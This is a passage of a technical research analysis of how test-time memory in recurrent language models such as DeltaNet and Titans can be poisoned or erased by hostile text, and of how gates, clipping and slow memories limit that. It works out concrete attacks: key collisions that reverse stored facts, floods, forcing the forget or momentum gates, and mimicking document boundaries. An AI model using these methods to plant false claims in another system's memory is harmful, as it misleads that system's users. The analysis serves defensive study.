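With d = 64 and β = 0.5, each write removes 1/128 of the remaining expected read. About 88 writes halve it, 128 writes leave 37%, and just under 300 leave 10%. Doubling d or halving β roughly doubles the number of writes needed.

The calculation assumes a fixed write gate, no forget gate or momentum, and one write at a time. A forget gate would speed up the erasure. A trained write gate might slow it down by lowering β for junk input. If β fell to 0.05, the same 128 writes would leave 90% intact.

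Keys in a trained model won't be uniformly random either, which can help the attacker. If all keys, old and new, lie in 16 of the 64 dimensions, the formula applies with d = 16, and 128 writes leave less than 2%.

A flood also adds noise. Suppose the old value was 1 and the attacker's values are +1 or −1 at random. After 128 writes, reading the old key returns 0.37 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.51, so the result has the wrong sign nearly a quarter of the time.

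In practice, though, values are vectors, which makes the stored content much harder to destroy. Suppose every value is a unit vector with 64 entries, and the model picks the known value that best matches what it reads. After 128 writes, the right value scores 0.37 on average. An unrelated value scores around zero, with a standard deviation of only about 0.06, because the noise spreads over 64 directions. Among a few thousand candidates, the best wrong one would score perhaps 0.25, and the right value's average score falls to that level only after roughly 180 writes.

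This is why "capacity" has no single meaning. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) finds that capacity depends sharply on how retrieval is defined, and studies a version in which the right target only has to score highest. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) studies the largest number of associations a matrix can store at a given d. A test-time memory may fall well short of this maximum because it has to write each pair as it arrives.

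The flood has to use varied inputs, because a thousand copies of one sentence mostly rewrite the same few directions. An attacker who can choose keys precisely would put them at right angles to each other. With β = 1 and values of zero, 64 such writes empty a 64-dimensional memory, while 64 random writes leave 37%. The gain is smaller at β = 0.5, with two rounds of the 64 right-angled writes leaving 25%, compared with 37% for 128 random writes.

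### One write at the right key

Now suppose the attacker knows roughly where the target is stored. The memory holds one association, which returns 1 at key k₀. The attacker writes −5 at a key whose cosine with k₀ is 0.6 (for unit vectors, the cosine is the same as the dot product). The memory returns 0.6 at the attacker's key, so the residual is −5.6. With β = 0.5, the old read becomes

1 + 0.5 × 0.6 × (−5.6) = −0.68

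One write has reversed the sign of the stored value. No number of random writes can do this on average, because they only shrink the expected read towards zero.

Much of the effect comes from the size of −5. If the model limits values to between −1 and 1, the attacker can write at most −1, and a single write leaves 0.52. Repeating it takes the old read down further, still far more cheaply than a flood:

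| Old read | Writes of −1 at a key with cosine 0.6 | Random writes for the same average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 1 | about 83 |
| 0.28 | 2 | about 162 |
| 0.16 | 3 | about 234 |

With values limited in this way, repeated writes stop changing the memory once it returns −1 at the attacker's key. By then, the read at the old key has fallen to 0.04. To make that read negative, the attacker needs a key whose cosine with the old key is above about 0.62.

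The targeted attack takes few tokens, but the attacker must know how to produce keys close to the target's. In 64 dimensions, the chance that a random key has a cosine of 0.6 or more with a given target is less than one in ten million. A white-box attacker can adjust the wording of a passage until its keys fit. A black-box attacker can restate the subject of the target, for example by giving a new delivery date for the same contract, and hope that similar words produce similar keys. The collision also has to happen in enough heads and layers to change the answer, whereas a flood affects all of them without planning.

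A flood degrades everything in the memory, including whatever the attacker stored there earlier, whereas a collision spares associations whose keys are at right angles to its own. After a collision, the model goes on answering other questions normally, so a user would be less likely to notice the attack.

### A collision that no gate setting can prevent

In both calculations, a smaller β would have limited the damage. Oh and colleagues construct a case in which no choice of gates preserves every answer. A memory with two-dimensional keys stores "No" at k₁, then "Yes" at k₂ and k₃. All three keys have length one, and k₁ = k₂ + k₃, so k₁ has a cosine of 0.5 with each of the others. The values for Yes and No are at right angles, and No is √2 times as long as Yes. The model must then answer a question about one of the three keys, chosen at random.

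An additive memory returns No for all three keys, which is wrong for two of them. DeltaNet gets one wrong even with the best possible gates, and adding a forget gate does not help. Because reads are linear, the read at k₁ is always the sum of the reads at k₂ and k₃, so if both of those favour Yes, the read at k₁ does too.

The best gates in the proof write the original No at only a quarter of full strength, giving up that answer to protect the later ones. With β = 1 throughout, the same equations give two errors: k₁ now returns Yes, and k₂ returns No.

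In this example, an attacker can overturn an answer without writing at its key, using two statements about neighbouring subjects that can both be correct. But the example depends on an exact relation between three keys in a very small space. In a real model, the attacker would have to find text whose keys come close to that relation.

As a remedy, Oh and colleagues propose a second, slower memory. It holds a running average of the fast memory's past states, and a gate sets how much each read draws on each memory. With suitable gates, this recovers all three answers in the example, because the average still includes the state from before the two Yes writes.

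A slow copy like this should limit the damage from a short attack. At the start of training, each step replaces about a thousandth of the average, so 100 hostile writes would replace only around 9% of it. However, training changes these rates, and the read gate starts out drawing almost entirely on the fast memory. The average also keeps the attacker's content after the fast memory has lost it. Oh and colleagues tested the design on ordinary tasks, not against hostile input.

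### Separate erasing, and protecting stored keys

*Gated DeltaNet-2* takes a different approach to the same problem. Its separate erase and write gates are vectors, with one erase gate in b for each entry of the key and one write gate in w for each entry of the value. Leaving out the forget gate, the update is

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + (wₜ⊙vₜ − Mₜ₋₁(bₜ⊙kₜ))kₜᵀ

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The model can therefore remove what some parts of a key return while keeping the rest.

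This gives limited protection against a collision. In the example with −5, the old read fell by 1.68, of which 0.18 came from erasing and 1.5 from the new value spilling over onto the old key. Closing every erase gate would leave the old read at −0.5 instead of −0.68. The update would still add the new value along k itself, so only a smaller write gate or a different key would prevent the spill.

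The erase gate can also be dangerous by itself. *Gated DeltaNet-2* includes an optional variant in which b ranges up to 2, which lets the memory change in more varied ways from step to step. If a token set every b to 2 and every w to 0, it would store nothing, but the memory would return the negative of the old value at that key. It is unknown whether any text drives a trained model's gates that far.

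Tracking which keys are in use gives more thorough protection. *Recursive least squares*, the rule Morrill and Zemel favour, does this with a second matrix that summarises all past keys. Each update fits the new pair while disturbing the reads at old keys as little as possible. In the collision example, the rule would write −5 only along the part of the attacker's key that is perpendicular to k₀, so the old read would stay at almost exactly 1.

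In the 256-token test, this rule recalled every token. At 512 tokens, twice the dimension, accuracy declined gradually. The rule requires a second matrix as large as the memory.

Least squares without forgetting also favors whoever writes first, because it gives equal weight to every value it has seen at a key. If an attacker states a false value nine times and a correct one follows once, the memory returns nine-tenths of the false value plus a tenth of the correct one. A delta-rule memory with β = 0.5 would move halfway to the correct value after that one write. So a rule that makes it hard for later writes to evict earlier ones also makes early poisoning harder to undo, and some forgetting is probably necessary if documents can contain errors.

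### Recall as the number of pairs grows

Length alone seems to be a poor way to flood a trained model's memory. Larson (2026), in *Constant-Memory Recall*, trained a small DeltaNet variant to remember 32 new key-value pairs per sequence. When choosing among the values in the sequence, the model picked the right one 99.95% of the time. Its accuracy stayed nearly perfect when filler containing no new pairs extended the text before the question to 1,798 tokens. If each filler token had written at a random key with a wide-open gate, most of the stored pairs should have faded. The model had evidently learned to write filler weakly, or at keys that didn't interfere with the pairs.

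The needle-in-a-haystack tests of Oh and colleagues show a similar pattern in larger models. Each test hides information in a long text and asks for it at the end. All the models have 1.3 billion parameters and learned from 100 billion tokens, in sequences of about 4,000. These are the percentages of correct answers at that length:

| Model | One number in repetitive text | One number in natural text | One of several key-value pairs |
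|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 100.0 | 80.6 | 30.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 91.6 | 89.8 | 25.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 99.8 | 74.2 | 23.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 with slow memory | 98.8 | 65.2 | 39.8 |
| Transformer | 98.4 | 86.2 | 77.0 |

Thousands of tokens of repetitive text did little harm to the recurrent models. Natural text did more, and a few competing pairs did by far the most. The competing pairs presumably resemble the target, so their keys may well overlap with the target's key. This fits the calculations, which imply that an attacker should do more damage with a handful of similar statements than with pages of padding. But the test doesn't measure keys, and the filler wasn't designed to do damage. Text tuned to hold the write gates open could be far more destructive than natural text of the same length.

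These scores also make it doubtful that separate erase and write gates solve the problem. *Gated DeltaNet-2* reports better multi-key retrieval than Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention. But the version that Oh and colleagues trained scored below both Gated DeltaNet and plain DeltaNet on multi-key retrieval at all three lengths they tested. Adding the slow memory raised its score from 45.2% to 76.4% at about 1,000 tokens, but only from 23.8% to 39.8% at 4,000.

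Small recall experiments don't reliably locate a capacity limit. *Variational Linear Attention* (2026) reports that DeltaNet's accuracy fell to 1% with 24 pairs in a 32-dimensional memory, and attributes this to its single gate failing to protect old associations. But ordinary attention, which keeps every pair and has no such limit, reached only about 7% in the same test. Failed training could explain both results. Larson's experiments had the same problem. Accuracy in a test with 48 pairs stayed near chance after a quarter of the usual training, which he treats as uninformative about capacity, and his attention baseline never learned the task.

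### Deep memories

Neither formula holds if the memory is a *multi-layer perceptron* (MLP), as it may be in Titans. For a small write and a single-number output, the change in the read at an old key is approximately

2θK(k₀, k)r

where K measures how far the reads at the two keys depend on the same weights. In a matrix memory K is just the dot product k·k₀, which never changes. In an MLP it depends on the current weights, so each write alters which keys will collide next. A forced write may also be too large for the approximation.

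Keys at right angles no longer prevent interference either. In a wide hidden layer with random weights and the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, two inputs at right angles produce hidden features with a cosine of about 0.32, whereas random 64-dimensional keys typically have a cosine of around 0.125, positive or negative. Training may well push the features apart, but neither an attacker nor a defender can assume that two subjects with different keys are stored separately.

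An MLP probably holds more. If its earlier layers stayed fixed, its last layer could store as many exact associations as it has hidden features, which can be several times d. Schlag and colleagues raised capacity in this way by expanding the keys in their experiments. Oh and colleagues describe neural memories as more expressive but slower to compute. A flood should therefore need more tokens, but how many more is unclear because the earlier layers also change. Those changes shift the hidden features of old keys, so a stored value can be lost even if no later write overlaps with it in the last layer.

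A white-box attacker doesn't need a formula, because they can run the memory on candidate passages and check what it returns for the old key. Without white-box access, near-collisions become harder to predict. An exact collision still works, because a write at the same key always depends on the same weights. Restating the target's subject in its original words therefore remains the obvious attack to try.

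## Momentum and forgetting: when they spread an attacker's write and when they damp it

The calculations for floods and collisions left out momentum and forgetting, two terms of the Titans update that make a token's effect depend on what comes after it. Momentum keeps adding a token's gradient to the memory after the token has passed, while forgetting shrinks everything in the memory, whether or not an attacker wrote it.

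Neither momentum nor forgetting is a security measure. Behrouz and colleagues added forgetting so that a memory of limited capacity could drop what it no longer needs over millions of tokens. Momentum is meant to keep the memory learning after a burst of surprise. *Mela* (2026), a later memory design, keeps both terms for similar reasons and adds that momentum speeds up learning when successive updates point the same way.

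For a matrix memory, the equations don't quite match this account of momentum. The part of the update that carries over is old residuals multiplied by old keys, so it repeats earlier writes and contains nothing about the current token's key or value. If a surprising sentence came from an attacker, the memory keeps storing the attacker's content while it processes the harmless tokens that follow.

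### How one write grows after its token has passed

Suppose the gates are constant, and let r = 1 − α be the fraction of the memory that each update keeps. A token arrives and adds u = −θ∇ℓ to the update S. At the next update S still contains ηu, then η²u, and so on. Each of these amounts enters the memory and from then on shrinks by a factor of r per update. After m updates, counting the token's own as the first, that one token has contributed

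(rᵐ⁻¹ + rᵐ⁻²η + … + ηᵐ⁻¹)u = [(rᵐ − ηᵐ)/(r − η)]u

*Nested Learning* gives 0.9 as the usual momentum setting in ordinary neural-network training. With η = 0.9 and α = 0.01, the contribution develops as follows, in multiples of u:

| Updates | With momentum | Without momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4.01 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 6.17 | 0.91 |
| 25 | 7.84 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 6.67 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 4.07 | 0.37 |
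| 200 | 1.49 | 0.14 |

The contribution peaks at about 7.8 times its original size after some 25 updates, and falls back below its original size about 240 updates after the write. Without forgetting, it would approach 1/(1 − η), or 10 times its original size. Liu and colleagues prove the matching result that, in memories with a linear last layer and no forgetting, momentum multiplies each write by a sum of products of the later momentum gates.

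Every honest token's gradient grows by the same factor, and training can compensate with a smaller write gate, so this growth doesn't by itself favour the attacker. It does delay the effect of the attack, so someone who inspected the memory right after a hostile passage would find only a fraction of the passage's eventual effect. The growth phase is fairly short. At η = 0.9, the current gradient and the 43 before it make up 99% of the momentum, so a few dozen tokens after the passage, the attacker's gradient has almost stopped adding to the memory.

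Real gates aren't constant, although Behrouz and colleagues suggest fixing them within each chunk to speed up training.

### How later tokens push back

The formula also treats later gradients as fixed, which is exactly right in two cases. First, in a matrix memory, the attacker's write doesn't change the residual of a later token whose key is orthogonal to the attacker's. Second, Titans computes all the gradients in a chunk from the memory's state at the start of that chunk, so the write can't change any gradient in its own chunk. If the attacker's passage comes early in a long chunk, its effect may peak before later gradients can correct it.

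Otherwise, later tokens with overlapping keys do react. Suppose a hostile token pushes the read at some key off by 1, and every later token restates the correct value at that key. With an update after each token and no forgetting, the error e follows

eₙ = (1 + η − β)eₙ₋₁ − ηeₙ₋₂

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) derives the same recursion for Polyak's heavy-ball method, a standard form of momentum in optimisation. With η = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the error grows to 2.6 over the first three corrections because the momentum from the attacker's write still outweighs them. By then the corrections have built up their own momentum, which carries the error past zero around the ninth correction and to about −1.6 at the thirteenth, so the memory is wrong in the opposite direction. Without momentum, the error would have shrunk from the first correction, reaching about a quarter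 of its original size by the thirteenth.

So repeating honest input keeps the error far below the factor of 10 that fixed gradients would give, but it can overshoot. At η = 0.9, this oscillation appears for any β between about 0.003 and 3.8. *MDN* (2026), which adds momentum to a delta-rule memory, finds that momentum allows damped oscillations that ordinary decay and delta rules do not. It also warns that unconstrained gates can cause numerical failures during training, so it restricts them. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) leaves the control of such oscillations in these models to future work.

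Momentum also lets copies of one statement move the memory further than the original residual, which was impossible in the earlier result on repetition. With the gates just used, five copies bring the memory roughly to the attacker's value, and nine take it to 1.6 times that value.

Contradictory text has the opposite effect. If successive gradients are equal in size but alternate in sign, they mostly cancel inside the momentum, and the size of S settles at 1/(1 + η) times one gradient, or about half. Gradients that all point the same way would build it up to 10 times one gradient. An attacker who wants to exploit momentum therefore needs text whose gradients keep pointing the same way, such as identical statements within a single chunk.

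### Forgetting removes the poison and everything else

Once its momentum has decayed, the attacker's write shrinks only through forgetting, unless later tokens overwrite it. A constant forget gate α halves the write about every 0.69/α updates, or about 69 updates for α = 0.01 and 690 for α = 0.001. The gate shrinks everything else in the memory at the same rate, so the write keeps the same proportion to honest content that arrived with it. With α = 0.01, reducing a false statement to 1% of its strength takes about 460 updates, and by then the memory has also lost 99% of what it held before the attack.

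Forgetting therefore removes the effect of an attack safely only if benign text keeps arriving and restores the useful content that was also forgotten. If a user reads a contract, then a hostile web page, and then asks about the contract, a higher constant α would weaken the memory of the contract more than that of the web page, because the contract came first.

The half-life is 0.69/α only if the memory decays more slowly than the momentum. The formula for a single write is symmetric in r and η, so if η is larger than r, the half-life depends on the momentum instead and is roughly 0.69/(1 − η) updates. A hostile write can then fade slowly even with a strong forget gate.

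### Erasing the memory through its forget gate

Because α depends on the current token, an attacker might use the forget gate to erase memory directly. Each update multiplies the old memory by 1 − α whatever the residual is, so even an input that the memory already predicts perfectly, with a gradient of zero, can erase earlier content. If text holds α at 0.05, 10% of the old memory remains after 45 updates and 0.6% after 100. A flood of random writes took nearly 300 tokens to reach 10% in a 64-dimensional memory, and would need more in a larger one. Erasure through the forget gate takes the same number of tokens at any size. A monitor that looks for high inner loss would miss this attack, and a limit on gradient size would not stop it.

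The gate can also erase older facts in one step while leaving most of an attacker's recent write. Behrouz and colleagues note that an α close to 1 clears the entire memory, but their equations leave the momentum untouched. Suppose the attacker's token comes just before one that sets α to 1, with η = 0.9 throughout and no other forgetting. Without the clearance, the attacker's gradient would have contributed 10u in total. The clearance removes only the first u, and the other 9u enter the emptied memory afterwards. A fact from 50 tokens earlier has almost nothing left in the momentum, so the clearance erases almost all of it.

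Erasing a memory that has several layers could make it harder to refill. For example, a memory might have two layers without bias terms, separated by an activation function that maps zero to zero. When all its weights are close to zero, it outputs almost nothing and the residual is large. But the gradient is tiny, because each layer's gradient is proportional to signals that pass through the other layer. The memory would then learn very slowly just after being erased, except where leftover momentum moved its weights.

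*ParaTTT* avoids this problem by splitting the weights into a trained part and a part that starts at zero for each sequence. Only the second part decays, so complete forgetting returns the memory to its trained starting point. The published Titans equation shrinks all the weights, including the trained starting values. An attacker could still erase a session's content from a memory like *ParaTTT*'s, but the memory would still work for the next document.

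All of this depends on finding text that opens the gate. Training should teach a forget gate to open where old content stops being useful, such as at the start of an unrelated document, though this is a guess. If so, an attacker might try to open it by imitating a document boundary, with a closing phrase, a new title and an abrupt change of subject. The closest experiments concern Mamba, a recurrent model whose forgetting also depends on its input.

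### Who controls the momentum gate

The momentum gate η also depends on the token. Behrouz and colleagues intend it to fall towards 0 when the subject changes, so that the previous surprise stops carrying over, and to rise towards 1 when a token is closely related to the ones before it.

If the gate works this way, it damps a crude attack. Suppose a hostile sentence about an unrelated matter sits in the middle of a contract. When the contract resumes, a token with η = 0 ends the attacker's momentum, and the hostile gradient contributes only u. If the sentence instead reads like part of the contract, and the next twenty tokens each set η = 0.95, the same gradient contributes about 13u without forgetting, even though those tokens are harmless and the attacker didn't write them. So momentum amplifies a hostile passage more when it blends into its surroundings, even if the first write is the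 same size.

This is risky for a web page's author because someone else's text may follow. The author can reduce the risk by writing a longer passage that states the false claim early and follows it with related sentences. A user who controls the whole prompt can supply those sentences.

The gate might also let an attacker weaken an honest fact without overwriting it. With η = 0.9, the fact's gradient would eventually contribute 10u, but if the next token sets η to 0, it contributes only u. A comment placed directly below an important announcement could in principle do this, provided the gate responds to its first words as it would to a change of subject. Order matters here too, because fifty tokens later the fact's contribution would already be close to 10u.

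### What happens when researchers remove the two terms

Behrouz and colleagues removed components one at a time from the Titans memory without attention, which gives an indication of how much trained models rely on momentum and forgetting. Accuracy on long-context tests fell from 92.7% to 87.1% without momentum and to 85.6% without forgetting. Accuracy on common-sense reasoning fell from 47.8% to 45.5% and 45.1%, respectively. Of the components they removed, these two made the largest difference to perplexity. The paper doesn't report the number of runs or error bars, so the small gap between the effects of momentum and forgetting is hard to interpret.

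*Nested Learning* reports the same pattern for Hope, but Liu and colleagues found something different in LaCT, the language model they had simplified step by step. These are the perplexities (lower is better):

| Model | With both terms, or momentum only for LaCT | Without momentum | Without forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titans memory | 27.01 | 28.98 | 29.04 |
| Hope | 12.24 | 13.58 | 13.71 |
| Simplified LaCT | 16.12 | 15.97 | not tested |

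Liu and colleagues found that removing momentum slightly improved LaCT. They argue that momentum only mixes old values together, and that the model can learn useful values without it. Their argument fits LaCT's inner-product loss particularly well, because the gradient of that loss doesn't shrink as the memory learns, so momentum isn't needed to keep updates going where the gradient is small. When they removed momentum, they had already reduced LaCT's memory to a single linear layer with no separate learning rate for each token. They expect their theory to cover Titans, but deferred testing it until an implementation is available.

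A designer worried about hostile writes could therefore perhaps drop momentum from a LaCT-style model without losing accuracy, while the same change in Titans or Hope would reduce accuracy somewhat. Dropping forgetting would prevent attackers from using it to erase stored content, with a similar loss of accuracy, but the memory would then keep poisoned content until something else overwrote it.

### Decision Titan: watching the gates over time

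Perplexity doesn't measure how long a particular write survives. The best evidence on that comes from *Decision Titan* (Waide and Lieck, 2026), which puts a Titans memory into a small model that learns to act from recorded examples. In the paper's X-Maze task, the model receives a series of instructions, waits, and then has to repeat them in order. Its attention covers only five time steps, so the memory, a two-layer network with four parallel heads, has to retain the instructions during the wait.

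To test momentum, Waide and Lieck trained models on series of nine instructions, each with ten possible values. They used waits of 46 to 50 steps or 96 to 100 steps, and for each range they trained five models with momentum and five without. All five models with momentum learned the task with the shorter wait, and two of five learned it with the longer one. None of the ten models without momentum learned it.

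Waide and Lieck also plotted the gates at every step. In every successful run with momentum, exactly one head kept η high, at around 0.95, throughout the episode. The failed runs had no such head. In the successful run they show for the longer wait, the forget gate stayed at about α = 0.3. They calculate that forgetting alone would have reduced a write from the first chunk to 0.056% of its size after 21 updates. The model still recalled the instructions, and they conclude that momentum had preserved them.

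The formula for a single write supports this. With r = 0.7 and η = 0.95, and later gradients held fixed, a write is still about 1.3 times its original size after 21 more updates. The head holds its content mainly in the momentum, which keeps adding it back to the weights.

In such a head, an attacker would erase stored content more lastingly by setting the momentum gate η to 0 than by setting the forgetting gate α to 1. After a single update with α = 1, the momentum would restore the old write to the weights, and five updates later it would be back to about 84% of the strength it would otherwise have had. After an update with η = 0, the content would remain only in the weights, which lose 30% of it per update, so less than 3% would be left after ten updates. The momentum would also protect a hostile write against forgetting. These figures are calculated from the plotted gate values, and Waide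 and Lieck did not try either intervention.

Two of the models without momentum learned the shorter wait after their training was extended to 6,000 batches. Both had settled on a much lower forget gate, around 0.05. So a model can learn to preserve information through either gate, and an attacker would have to find out which one a given model relies on.

Waide and Lieck then tested the successful models on delays of different lengths. Performance declined similarly with and without momentum, even though the forget gates were very different. They infer that forgetting doesn't limit how long the memory lasts, and that the most likely cause of the decline is gradual damage from later updates, even ones with nothing useful to store. If so, harmless text was slowly degrading these memories. But they reached this conclusion by elimination, and only two of the models they compared lacked momentum,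 one of which was undertrained.

In a related experiment, models that could handle a given wait sometimes failed on shorter ones. Waide and Lieck suggest that a stored signal needs time to build up as momentum reapplies it, as the rise to a peak after 25 updates would predict, but they didn't measure the signal. If a language model's memory behaved the same way, a question asked immediately after a hostile passage might get a better answer than one asked a few sentences later.

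The models are tiny and built on an unofficial implementation of Titans. Their inputs are instruction codes that closely resemble the training data, so nothing pushed the gates away from the behavior that training had rewarded. The experiments don't show whether unfamiliar input would make the one important head drop its momentum or carry a hostile update through the rest of the episode. An easy first test would be to insert a few adversarial steps into the waiting period and plot the same gates.

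## How far step-size limits and gradient clipping bound one input's influence

Designers limit the size of writes to keep training from diverging, and the same limits might restrain an attacker. A step-size limit caps the fraction of the residual that one write removes. Clipping caps the size of the residual or gradient before the write, but neither method limits the number of writes an attacker can make.

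### The stable range for one write

Each write at a unit key multiplies the residual by 1 − β, so repeated writes converge only if β is between 0 and 2. If β is below 1, the read approaches the value from one side. If β is between 1 and 2, the read overshoots the value, but by less each time. If β is 2, the residual alternates between r and −r.

For a key of any other length, the factor is 1 − β‖k‖². With β = 0.5, a unit key halves the error, but a key of length 3 multiplies it by −3.5. Titans avoids this by normalising its keys. *It's All Connected* also normalises its keys, citing training stability. The gate also needs a limit. Like DeltaNet, TTT layers pass a learned score through a sigmoid, which keeps their inner learning rate from exceeding a fixed base value.

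Normalising keys does not guarantee stability if the model expands them afterwards. *ATLAS* (2025), a successor to Titans, proposes adding products of a key's entries to the memory's input, alongside the entries themselves, to raise the memory's capacity. When the unit key (0.6, 0.8) is expanded to all products of up to two entries plus a constant, its squared length becomes about 2.77. The stable range then ends at β = 0.72 instead of 2. ATLAS can also learn weights for these products, which would change the limit again.

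An *implicit update* removes the dependence on key length. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Longhorn*, choose the new memory by minimising its distance from the old one plus β times the squared error that remains after the write. An ordinary gradient step uses the error before the write. The solution multiplies the residual by

1/(1 + β‖k‖²)

which always lies between 0 and 1. In the example with a key of length 3, the residual falls to 18% of its size and keeps its sign. Longhorn also passes β through a sigmoid, so a write at a unit key removes less than half of the residual.

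The model Liu and colleagues trained gives up part of this guarantee. The exact solution is hard to compute in parallel, so they keep only the part of the erasing step that acts on each key entry separately. The weights still can't grow without limit, but repetition can now push the read past the correct value. If text keeps repeating a pair with value 1 at the key (0.6, 0.8), the two weights tend towards 1/0.6 and 1/0.8, and the read tends towards 2. With 16 equal key entries and β = 0.5, the read is roughly correct after three copies, reaches about 10 after 48, and tends towards 16. These figures follow from the published equations, and later layers might offset some of the excess. But an attacker could again gain by repeating a statement, which the exact delta rule prevents.

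Even a perfectly stable step can do a lot of damage, because a write with β = 1 replaces whatever the key returned before.

### Why chunks break the limit

The stable range no longer holds when copies of one pair share a chunk, because each copy's gradient is computed without the others' updates. *It's All Connected* gives 16 or 64 tokens as the usual chunk size. With β = 0.2, sixteen copies written in turn leave about 3% of the residual. In a single chunk, they multiply it by 1 − 16 × 0.2 = −2.2, and a second such chunk leaves 4.84 times the original error. For b copies in a chunk, bβ has to stay below 2, so with β = 0.2 the error grows when a chunk holds more than ten copies.

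Momentum makes this worse. With η = 0.9 and no forgetting, the same sixteen copies leave an error of −16.3r at the end of the chunk. If they were written one at a time with the same momentum, the error would never fall below about −0.7r, because each gradient would be computed from weights that already include the earlier writes.

Varied text is much safer because its writes go to different places. The limit on β depends on how strongly the keys in a chunk pile up in one direction. For random keys in 64 dimensions, a standard approximation from random matrix theory gives the limits in the middle column:

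| Tokens in the chunk | Largest stable β, random keys | Largest stable β, identical keys |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 0.9 | 0.125 |
| 64 | about 0.5 | 0.031 |
| 512 | about 0.14 | 0.004 |

A model trained on ordinary prose could learn step sizes that work well for prose but make the memory's updates diverge on repetitive text. To exploit this, an attacker would need text whose keys are nearly identical. Repeating a word doesn't guarantee this, since the surrounding tokens also affect its key, but a long run of the same word might come close. Ordinary files also contain such runs, for example in tables with hundreds of empty cells, so a trained model may have learned to close its write gate when it reads them.

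The calculation doesn't apply to every model that works in chunks. In LaCT, the large-chunk design compared with Titans earlier, the inner-product loss makes no correction that could overshoot, so copies in a matrix memory add up. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) gives 512 tokens as an example of LaCT's chunk size and describes how LaCT averages the momentum gates over each chunk. This averaging happens to weaken one of the attacks on momentum. If η is 0 for one token and 0.9 for the other 511, the average is still 0.898.

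Large chunks also delay an attack. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) explains that in LaCT, reads within a chunk use the memory left by the previous chunk. A hostile passage therefore can't affect reads in its own chunk through this memory, but it can still affect them through attention.

There is some evidence that chunking hurts performance in ordinary use. *Titans Revisited* attributes the cases where its reimplementation failed to beat standard models to chunking. In one test, the models had to fill in hidden words in news articles, using sequences of 128 tokens and chunks of 32. The full model scored 0.0431 on F1, which combines precision and recall, compared with 0.0399 without its memory and 0.0420 for a conventional model. Larger chunks improved the score, but in this reimplementation the chunk size also sets how much text attention covers, so larger chunks give attention more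 context. The improvement therefore doesn't show whether computing gradients from the weights at the chunk's start does any harm.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the memory had limited influence on the output. The rest of the model was frozen, and only the memory was updated on news text. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy and F1 had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and they slowly declined with further passes. The text was ordinary news, so hostile writes could have a larger effect.

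### Clipping and the Huber loss

Clipping the residual at c shrinks it to length c if it is longer, without changing its direction. If the key has unit length, no write can then be larger than βc. In the first section, raising v from 3.02 to 23 made the write a thousand times larger. With a clip at 1, the same change makes it 50 times larger, because the residual goes from 0.02 to 1 instead of 20.

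The clip has to apply to each token separately. Suppose a chunk contains fifteen honest tokens with residuals of size 1 and one hostile token with a residual of size 20, all with keys at right angles to each other. The summed residual matrix has a norm of 20.4. Clipping only this sum to 4 shrinks every token's contribution by the same factor, leaving the hostile token at 3.9 and each honest token at 0.2, so an attacker can use the clip to suppress the honest text. Clipping each token to 1 first would leave all sixteen equal in size.

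The *Huber loss* builds a clip into the memory's objective. For an error a and a threshold δ, it is

a²/2 if |a| ≤ δ, and δ(|a| − δ/2) otherwise

The slope of the Huber loss grows with the error up to δ and then stays constant. If a matrix memory applies this loss to the length of the residual, the update is exactly the clipped write with threshold c = δ. In *It's All Connected*, Behrouz and colleagues propose the loss to handle unusual data rather than attackers, because squared error is sensitive to outliers. They compare the result to a coping mechanism for extreme events.

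YAAD, the model built on this idea, uses a slightly different rule. Above the threshold, it switches from the gradient of the squared loss to δ times the gradient of an ℓ₁ loss. If the ℓ₁ loss is the sum of absolute errors, as in the paper's general definition, the update keeps only the sign of each entry of the residual. For a value with 64 entries, the vector of signs has length 8, so a residual just above the threshold would cause a write of about 8δ times the step size, compared with 2δ times the step size just below it. The write doesn't grow any further above the threshold, but an attacker would gain by crossing it.

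The Huber loss limits only the error at the memory's output. YAAD's memory has two layers, and the size of a write to the second depends on the hidden features as well as the error. Bounding the whole write therefore requires clipping the gradient itself.

Another weakness is that δ depends on the input, so whoever writes the text also influences the clip. Fixing δ would prevent this, but it seems to cost accuracy. These are the average language scores from the paper's ablation, in which higher is better:

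| Version of YAAD | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 53.98 |
| Without the ℓ₁ part | 53.04 |
| Without the ℓ₂ part | 52.86 |
| With δ independent of the input | 52.19 |
| Without forgetting | 50.63 |

The fixed threshold δ did worse than removing the protection against outliers. The difference was less than one point and the paper's table has no error bars, so it may not mean much, but there is little reason in these results to fix δ.

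At 1.3 billion parameters, YAAD reached a perplexity of 15.18 on Wikipedia text, against 16.42 for Gated DeltaNet, and averaged 92.9% correct on needle-in-a-haystack tests, against 75.8%. But these results can't be credited to the Huber loss, because a sister model called Moneta did just as well with a loss that gives large errors more influence instead of less. Moneta sums the cubes of the absolute errors, so doubling the residual quadruples the gradient. It averaged 93.5% on the same needle tests and did best of all when the haystack was synthetic noise. Ordinary benchmarks evidently don't contain the kind of outlier that would separate the two losses.

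### The collision again, with a clip

The collision example gives a better idea of what clipping does to an attack. There, a single write of −5 at an overlapping key reversed the stored value. With the same β of 0.5 and cosine of 0.6, but the residual clipped at 1, each write lowers the old read by 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.3:

| Writes | Old read without a clip | Old read with a clip at 1 |
|---|---|---|
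| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.68 | 0.7 |
| 2 | −1.52 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −1.94 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −2.15 | −0.2 |

So with the clip, reversing the stored value takes four writes instead of one. The end point is the same with or without it: the memory returns −5 at the attacker's key, and the old read is −2.36. A limit on the written values does change the end point. In the earlier calculation, when the attacker could write no lower than −1, the old read never became negative, however often the attacker repeated the write.

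Clipping works better against the instability caused by chunks. With sixteen copies per chunk and β = 0.2, a clipped chunk can move the read by at most 3.2. An error of 1 becomes −2.2 after the first chunk, as before. The second chunk brings it back to 1, whereas without clipping it would grow to 4.84. The read keeps oscillating and is still useless, but it no longer diverges.

### A bound on total influence

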